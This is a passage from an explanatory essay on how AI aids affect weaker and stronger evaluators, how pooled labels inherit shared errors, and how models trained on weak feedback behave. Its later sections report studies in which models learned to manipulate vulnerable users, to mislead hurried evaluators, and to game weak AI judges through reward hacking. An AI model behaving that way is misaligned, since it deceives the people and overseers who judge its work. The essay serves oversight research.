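In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), the Kenyan researchers offer an explanation for these different results. On a narrow task, people can often use an AI's output with little change, so even unskilled people benefit. On an open-ended task, they have to work out which suggestions suit their situation, and people with poor judgment may follow plausible but harmful ones.

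The same list of suggestions can help one business owner and harm another. Suppose an adviser offers five ideas, of which one would raise profits by 20 percent and each of the others would lower them by 5 percent. Owners who pick an idea at random break even on average. Those who recognise the good idea gain 20 percent, and those who choose a bad one because it is familiar lose 5 percent. Owners cannot follow the whole list, so their results depend less on the quality of the advice than on which idea they choose.

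The Kenyan result cannot test this explanation, because the researchers devised it to account for that result. The Argentine experiment supports it, since most people pasted the assistant's text and the gap narrowed. The customer service evidence partly supports it, since agents could send suggestions with one click and weaker agents did so more often. But the explanation doesn't predict that strong agents would get worse. Their decline needs another explanation, such as interruptions to a routine that already worked.

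The self-study experiment also fits only partly. Students had to decide what to ask and which answers to trust, and their gains depended on how well they could do this. Knowledge of the subject should also have helped them recognise a bad answer, but it made no clear difference, although the study could have missed a moderate effect.

Evidence from software development is harder to reconcile. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* cites three field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which less experienced developers gained more from an AI coding assistant. It also cites a study of more than 160,000 developers, in which mainly experienced ones gained. The explanation could account for both results only if developers used the AI's code differently in the two cases.

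None of these studies varied the form of the advice while keeping the task the same. The Kenyan and Argentine experiments also differed in who counted as weak and in whether they measured success by the quality of a written answer or by income over two months. Poor calibration, which limited the benefit of AI in the age-guessing experiment, could also explain some of the differences. A direct test would randomly assign people to receive either the AI's best suggestion or a list of five suggestions that included it.

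### Which evaluation tasks are similar

Evaluators can use a suggested label or a fact-checker's verdict on a single sentence as given. If the explanation is right, these aids should help weaker evaluators most, as long as the AI is more accurate than they are. But pasting the assistant's answers worked in Argentina because they were usually good, and developers employ evaluators partly to catch bad answers.

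A long critique is more like the Kenyan adviser. A contractor who receives ten possible bugs from a model such as CriticGPT has to decide which are real and which matter. An evaluator who questions a chatbot about a forty-page legal memorandum also has to choose what to ask. Weaker evaluators might prefer generic criticisms, such as a lack of detail, and overlook a correct one about a misread clause. They would also be less likely than a business owner to discover their mistake, because annotators rarely find out what happens after they submit a rating.

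Developers could give evaluators less to choose between by showing one criticism at a time, with its evidence, or by giving them an order in which to check things, much like the concept map. David Holtz, one of the researchers on the Kenyan study, told Columbia Business School that there is some evidence that human coaches can help people who lack the expertise to use AI advice well. For annotators, a coach could be an experienced colleague who goes through the first few critiques with them and explains which ones to ignore.

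## What weaker evaluators' errors do to the trained model

A business owner who follows bad advice loses money, but an annotator's mistake is combined with many other people's labels. If pooling the labels removes most individual mistakes, a gap between stronger and weaker annotators may hardly affect the trained model. Whether pooling removes them depends largely on whether the annotators make the same mistakes.

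### When mistakes cancel out

Suppose three raters each judge 70 percent of answers correctly and make their mistakes independently. All three are right on 34.3 percent of answers and exactly two are right on another 44.1 percent, so a majority vote is right 78.4 percent of the time. With nine such raters, the figure is 90.1 percent.

This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem, which dates to 1785 (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2024, *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems*). According to *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026), the classical theorem assumes that voters choose between two options, are equally competent, are right more often than wrong, and decide independently.

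Weak raters can be useful in such a pool, but the developer needs many of them. It takes 17 independent raters who are 60 percent accurate to match one who is 80 percent accurate. On this view, the gap between weak and strong raters makes good labels more expensive but doesn't limit their quality.

A reward model pools judgments across many similar pairs of answers, so random slips do not reverse its scores even when only one person rates each pair. Some errors that raters share are also harmless. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) distinguishes errors that shift the scores of all answers to a prompt from errors that favour particular answers. The same answer still wins if every rater gives every answer an extra point, but averaging scores will not correct the error if every rater is too generous to long answers.

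### When an aid gives everyone the same mistakes

If the three raters all follow an aid that is right 75 percent of the time, each rater's accuracy rises by 5 points, but the majority's accuracy falls from 78.4 percent to 75, because three copies of one verdict contain no more information than a single copy. The accuracy of a panel of nine would fall from 90.1 percent to 75.

Partial deference does less damage. If each rater adopts the aid's verdict on a random fifth of the answers, and their own mistakes are unrelated to the aid's, the majority's accuracy rises slightly, to 78.9 percent. It falls below the unaided figure once raters defer on more than about a third of the answers. When they defer on half, each rater is 72.5 percent accurate and the majority is 77.5 percent accurate.

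The effect can be worse when the evaluators differ in skill. In the next example, a panel has one strong evaluator, who is right 80 percent of the time, and two weak ones, who are each right 60 percent of the time. Only the weak ones copy the aid.

| | Weak evaluators work alone | Weak evaluators copy the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between strong and weak | 20 points | 5 points |
| Average individual accuracy | 66.7% | 76.7% |
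| Majority vote | 74.4% | 75% |
| Vote weighted by each person's accuracy | 80% | 75% |

The gap shrinks by three quarters and the average rises by 10 points, but the majority vote hardly improves. The two evaluators who copy the aid always agree, so the strong evaluator can't outvote them when the aid is wrong. A narrower gap doesn't by itself show that an aid has improved the training data.

When raters copy an aid's mistakes, a reward model can lose even more accuracy than a panel. Suppose unaided raters are 70 percent accurate on every kind of question. With enough labels, the reward model learns to prefer the right answer on all of them. If the raters then copy an aid that is always wrong about one kind of question, such as the heights of buildings, the reward model learns to prefer the wrong answers to those questions, however many labels it gets. But if the aid's mistakes are scattered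 randomly among similar questions, the reward model can average them out.

A less accurate supervisor can be more useful for training a model if the model inherits fewer of its errors. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) expresses this mathematically for a "student" model trained by several weak supervisors, separating the part of their error that the student inherits from the part it does not. The student trained on the best mix of supervisors outperforms the best single supervisor exactly when the inherited error, plus a term that does not depend on the mix, is smaller than that supervisor's own error.

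### How much judges' errors overlap

If every pair of judges has the same correlation ρ between their errors, *n* judges are worth about

n / [1 + (n − 1)·ρ]

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) has its main finding about AI judges in its title. Under this formula, nine judges count as two when ρ is about 0.44.

Combining similar judges may therefore improve accuracy very little. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best AI judge was right 89.55 percent of the time and the best three-judge majority 89.61 percent. A majority of three judges with that accuracy and independent errors would have been right about 97 percent of the time. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three language models repeated a different type of model's confident wrong answer in 82 of 83 cases. The answer key could be mistaken in some of these cases.

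People can share mistakes too, especially when they see the same suggestions, as the New York annotators did. Even without an aid, annotators working to the same tight deadline may all skip the same checks.

### Weighting raters by estimated accuracy

A developer can give more weight to more accurate raters. If raters make independent mistakes on two-option questions, the best weight for a rater of accuracy *p* is ln(p / (1 − p)). This is 1.39 for the strong evaluator in the table and 0.41 for each weak one. The two weak evaluators together therefore cannot outvote the strong one, and the panel is right 80 percent of the time.

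Developers often have no answer key for calculating these weights. A model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 estimates each rater's accuracy and which answers are good at the same time. It usually starts by treating the majority's verdicts as correct. It then estimates how often each rater gives each verdict when the answer is good and when it is bad, and uses these rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is good. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing much. Because it has separate rates for good and bad answers, it can correct for a rater who approves nearly everything.

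*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) tested reliability weights, also estimated without an answer key, on panels drawn from nine AI models. Every seven-model panel did at least as well as its best member, and the average advantage was 1.8 points. Of the 84 three-model panels, 82 percent also matched or beat their best member, but the average across all 84 was 0.7 points below the best member. The other 18 percent must therefore have fallen short by an average of about 4 points or more, which suggests that the method is risky for the small panels common in annotation.

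Copying can defeat this kind of weighting. In the example with one strong evaluator, the majority verdict is always the aid's verdict once the weak evaluators copy it. The Dawid-Skene procedure would then estimate the weak evaluators' accuracy at 100 percent, because they always agree with the majority. The strong evaluator agrees with the aid only 65 percent of the time and would therefore get the lowest accuracy estimate on the panel.

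Weighting raters' votes can also penalize honest disagreement. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) describes a system that adjusts each annotator's weight according to whether their vote agreed with the consensus. If a rater who knows about the Chrysler Building rejects the Eiffel Tower answer while everyone else approves it, a system like this will give that rater less weight next time. Occasional checks against expert verdicts would reduce the problem. Votes can also be weighted by confidence, as in the debate panels of Carro and colleagues, but this helps only where confident judges are more often right.

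### Screening out weak raters

Developers can also exclude weak raters, as many do with skills tests. *CoEval* (2026) provides evidence for doing this with AI judges. A selected panel of two had a reliability of 0.70, where 1 is perfect, but adding judges who agreed less with the others lowered it to 0.45 and then 0.40. However, reliability here measures how consistent judges are with each other, so people who all copied the same aid would score very well.

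Excluding judges can remove useful variety. *JudgeMoE* (2026) found that weak AI judges did harm when a panel's combined scores were already too spread out. When the scores were too concentrated on a few values, weak judges could be harmless or even helpful, because they spread the scores out.

With human raters, screening can also remove legitimate points of view. If 30 percent of annotators prefer a blunt answer to a polite one, a method that assumes one correct verdict will treat them as unreliable. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead trains several reward functions, so that the share scoring each answer higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it, which is 30 percent for the blunt answer in this example.

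The same method would preserve a false belief about the Empire State Building if 30 percent of annotators held it. Developers therefore need to separate questions of taste from questions of fact before deciding how to handle disagreement, though many AI answers involve both.

### Routing items to suitable raters

A rater who is weak overall may still be good at some items. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) chose AI judges separately for each item, and these judges were better than fixed panels at assessing whether summaries were complete and whether answers were based on their sources. The AI's confidence can also determine who rates an item, as when Jain and colleagues sent people only the sentences the AI was unsure about.

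*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes a way to use specialists who cannot solve the whole problem. A question has several possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. The system picks one specialist at random and asks only whether the answer in their field is correct. For example, a cardiologist may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient has.

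If the specialists rule out one of *K* options per question, and an AI avoids the ruled-out option a share *q* of the time, its estimated accuracy is

(K − 1)·q − (K − 2)

On questions with four options, an AI that avoids the ruled-out option 90 percent of the time has an estimated accuracy of 70 percent. A researcher would need nearly four times as many labels to make this estimate as precise as one from complete answers. Yin and colleagues also used such estimates to guide the automatic design of AI agents, and the agents' performance improved.

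The method works better when evaluators don't know an answer than when they are wrong about it. With four options, a 1-point error in *q* becomes a 3-point error in the estimate. Routing items to specialists also means that fewer people see each one, so a specialist's mistaken belief may affect every label in their field without anyone outvoting it.

### Feedback from people who are easy to please

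In 2024, Williams, Carroll and others studied what happens when training rewards a model for pleasing fallible people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were vulnerable, meaning that they would reward harmful or manipulative replies. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to treat them differently while behaving appropriately with everyone else, which made the problem hard to detect from average behaviour. Filtering the training data with AI judges helped in some settings and backfired in others.

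A small group of weak annotators would not necessarily have the same effect, because the model's input usually doesn't identify who will rate its answer. Suppose weak annotators approve a confident wrong answer 80 percent of the time and a cautious correct one 50 percent of the time, while strong annotators approve the wrong answer 30 percent of the time and the correct one 70 percent. If the input doesn't distinguish the two groups, the wrong answer earns more approval only when weak annotators make up more than 57 percent of the pool. If it does, perhaps because the annotators wrote the prompts, training rewards wrong answers to weak annotators even when they are a small minority.

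The other experiment, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by Wen, Zhong and others, measured the effect on human evaluators who had only 3 to 10 minutes to judge answers about long texts or solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that the evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the texts and 18 for the programs.

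These people judged the models' outputs before and after training. During training, reward models and simple program tests provided the feedback in place of human raters. The experiment therefore shows that training can make outputs harder for hurried people to judge, but not that feedback from hurried people produces a worse model than feedback from unhurried people. Both 2024 experiments used models much weaker than today's.

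### Training against weak AI judges

Later experiments mostly replaced the human rater with an AI judge, which makes it easier to vary the judge's ability. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models on school mathematics problems using their own judgments as the reward. When the models had to answer without working through the problem, the share of answers they accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, but the share of answers that were correct stayed at about 20 percent.

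Using a panel did not solve the problem. Zhou had three judges from different model families assess the answers and accepted an answer only if all three approved it. The panel accepted 44 percent of the wrong answers before training and 55 percent afterwards. In one test, all three judges approved 581 wrong answers, when about 497 would be expected if their judgments were independent. Using the panel's verdict as the reward during training did not help either.

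The gap between how often a judge accepts a model's answers and how often they are correct cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so a model that is usually right has fewer chances to mislead its judge. When Zhou let a model reason step by step, it was right about 84 percent of the time and the gap was only about 9 percentage points.

Making the judge commit to its own answer first reduced its acceptance of wrong answers from 71.9 to 1.2 percent. That is a much larger reduction than cognitive forcing achieved with people in the meal experiment, but the judge could solve about 93 percent of the problems on its own. Zhou's mathematical bound shows that a judge that answers independently and accepts only matching answers can accept wrong answers no more often than it makes mistakes itself, so a judge that fails on 40 percent of the problems has much weaker protection.

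In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) compared AI judges of different ability by training two small models on school mathematics in 12 model-judge pairings. The judges had no answer key and did not change during training. The table shows the results for the smaller model, which solved 33 percent of a separate set of problems before training. A judge's AUC is the chance that it scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one, so guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

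| Judge, with size in billions of parameters | AUC | Problems solved after training | Solutions the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 | 0.885 | 33% | 47% → 58% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 | 0.844 | 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Llama, 8 | 0.842 | 30% | 60% → 88% |
| OLMo-2, 7 | 0.829 | 21% | 59% → 94% |
| Llama, 3 | 0.762 | 11% | 60% → 91% |
| OLMo-2, 1 | 0.759 | 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 | 0.740 | 9% | 68% → 100% |

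By the end of training, the weakest judges accepted nearly everything, and the models they trained got much worse. When the reward was based on correct answers instead, the same model finished at 32 percent accuracy, so the training method alone does not explain the drops. The strongest judge did little harm but brought no improvement. For the larger model, rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 5.4 points, but no judge produced a clear gain.

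Wang also asked whether the judge's own ability matters more than its advantage over the model it trains. Across the 12 pairings, better judges were less deeply misled (a correlation of −0.69). In one planned comparison, the judge with the larger advantage was misled 3.5 times sooner, although it should have been misled later if advantage determined the timing. But 12 pairings were too few to separate the effects of ability and advantage statistically. Judges from different families differed widely even when they had similar sizes (7 or 8 billion parameters), so size alone was a poor guide.

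A developer can check whether a model has misled its judge by having a stronger judge score the same answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a panel of three stronger AI models to do this for training runs that differed only in the AI verifier. The panel and the verifier used the same prompts and rubrics, so a gap between their scores suggested errors by the verifier. The panel was an imperfect reference, since its members' macro-F1 against human graders in medicine and science was about 80 out of 100, roughly the level at which human graders agree with each other.

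*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), from Google DeepMind, tested a way to help an AI judge that was weaker than the model it supervised during training. Adding an opponent to argue against the model made the judge harder to mislead. Wang reports that when the judge was weakened further, the model began to mislead it sooner. This is the closest experiment to helping a weak human evaluator and then training a model on that person's judgments.

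Training can still improve a model when its judge makes errors. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), acceptance and correctness both rose when the starting share of verifier errors was 0.1, but correctness fell as acceptance rose when that share was 0.5. If human feedback works similarly, the same loss of accuracy could matter little when annotators are otherwise accurate but a great deal when they are not.

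### Which links have direct evidence

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Suggested labels make annotators' verdicts more alike | Experiments with people |
| Shared errors survive pooling | Mathematics, and tests with AI judges |
| Training can increase approval without increasing correctness | Experiments with hurried people as final evaluators, and with AI judges |
| A weaker judge produces a worse model | Experiments with AI judges, one judge at a time |
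| A model can treat a small, easily misled group differently | Experiment with simulated users |
| An aid for a weak judge improves training | Experiment with AI judges |
| An aid that widens the gap between human evaluators makes the model worse | Inferred |

The last link is uncertain partly because few researchers have studied the people who supply the judgments. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* that the cognitive and social properties of these judgments have not been studied enough. They name five bottlenecks in human supervision, including biased judgment, limited attention and limited expertise, and propose addressing them with methods from the cognitive and social sciences.

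Juries of human raters are an obvious place to use such methods. Pooling raters' confidence-weighted responses, letting them discuss their preferences or giving them more time might improve alignment, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists these as open research questions. The debate panels showed that pooling can make verdicts more accurate, but nobody trained a model on those verdicts.

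It is also unclear whether the inferred effect of a wider gap between evaluators is good or bad for the trained model. An aid that widens the gap could still improve the model if the stronger evaluators catch errors that everyone used to miss and the weaker ones add only scattered mistakes. An aid that narrows the gap by giving everyone the same blind spot could make the model worse.
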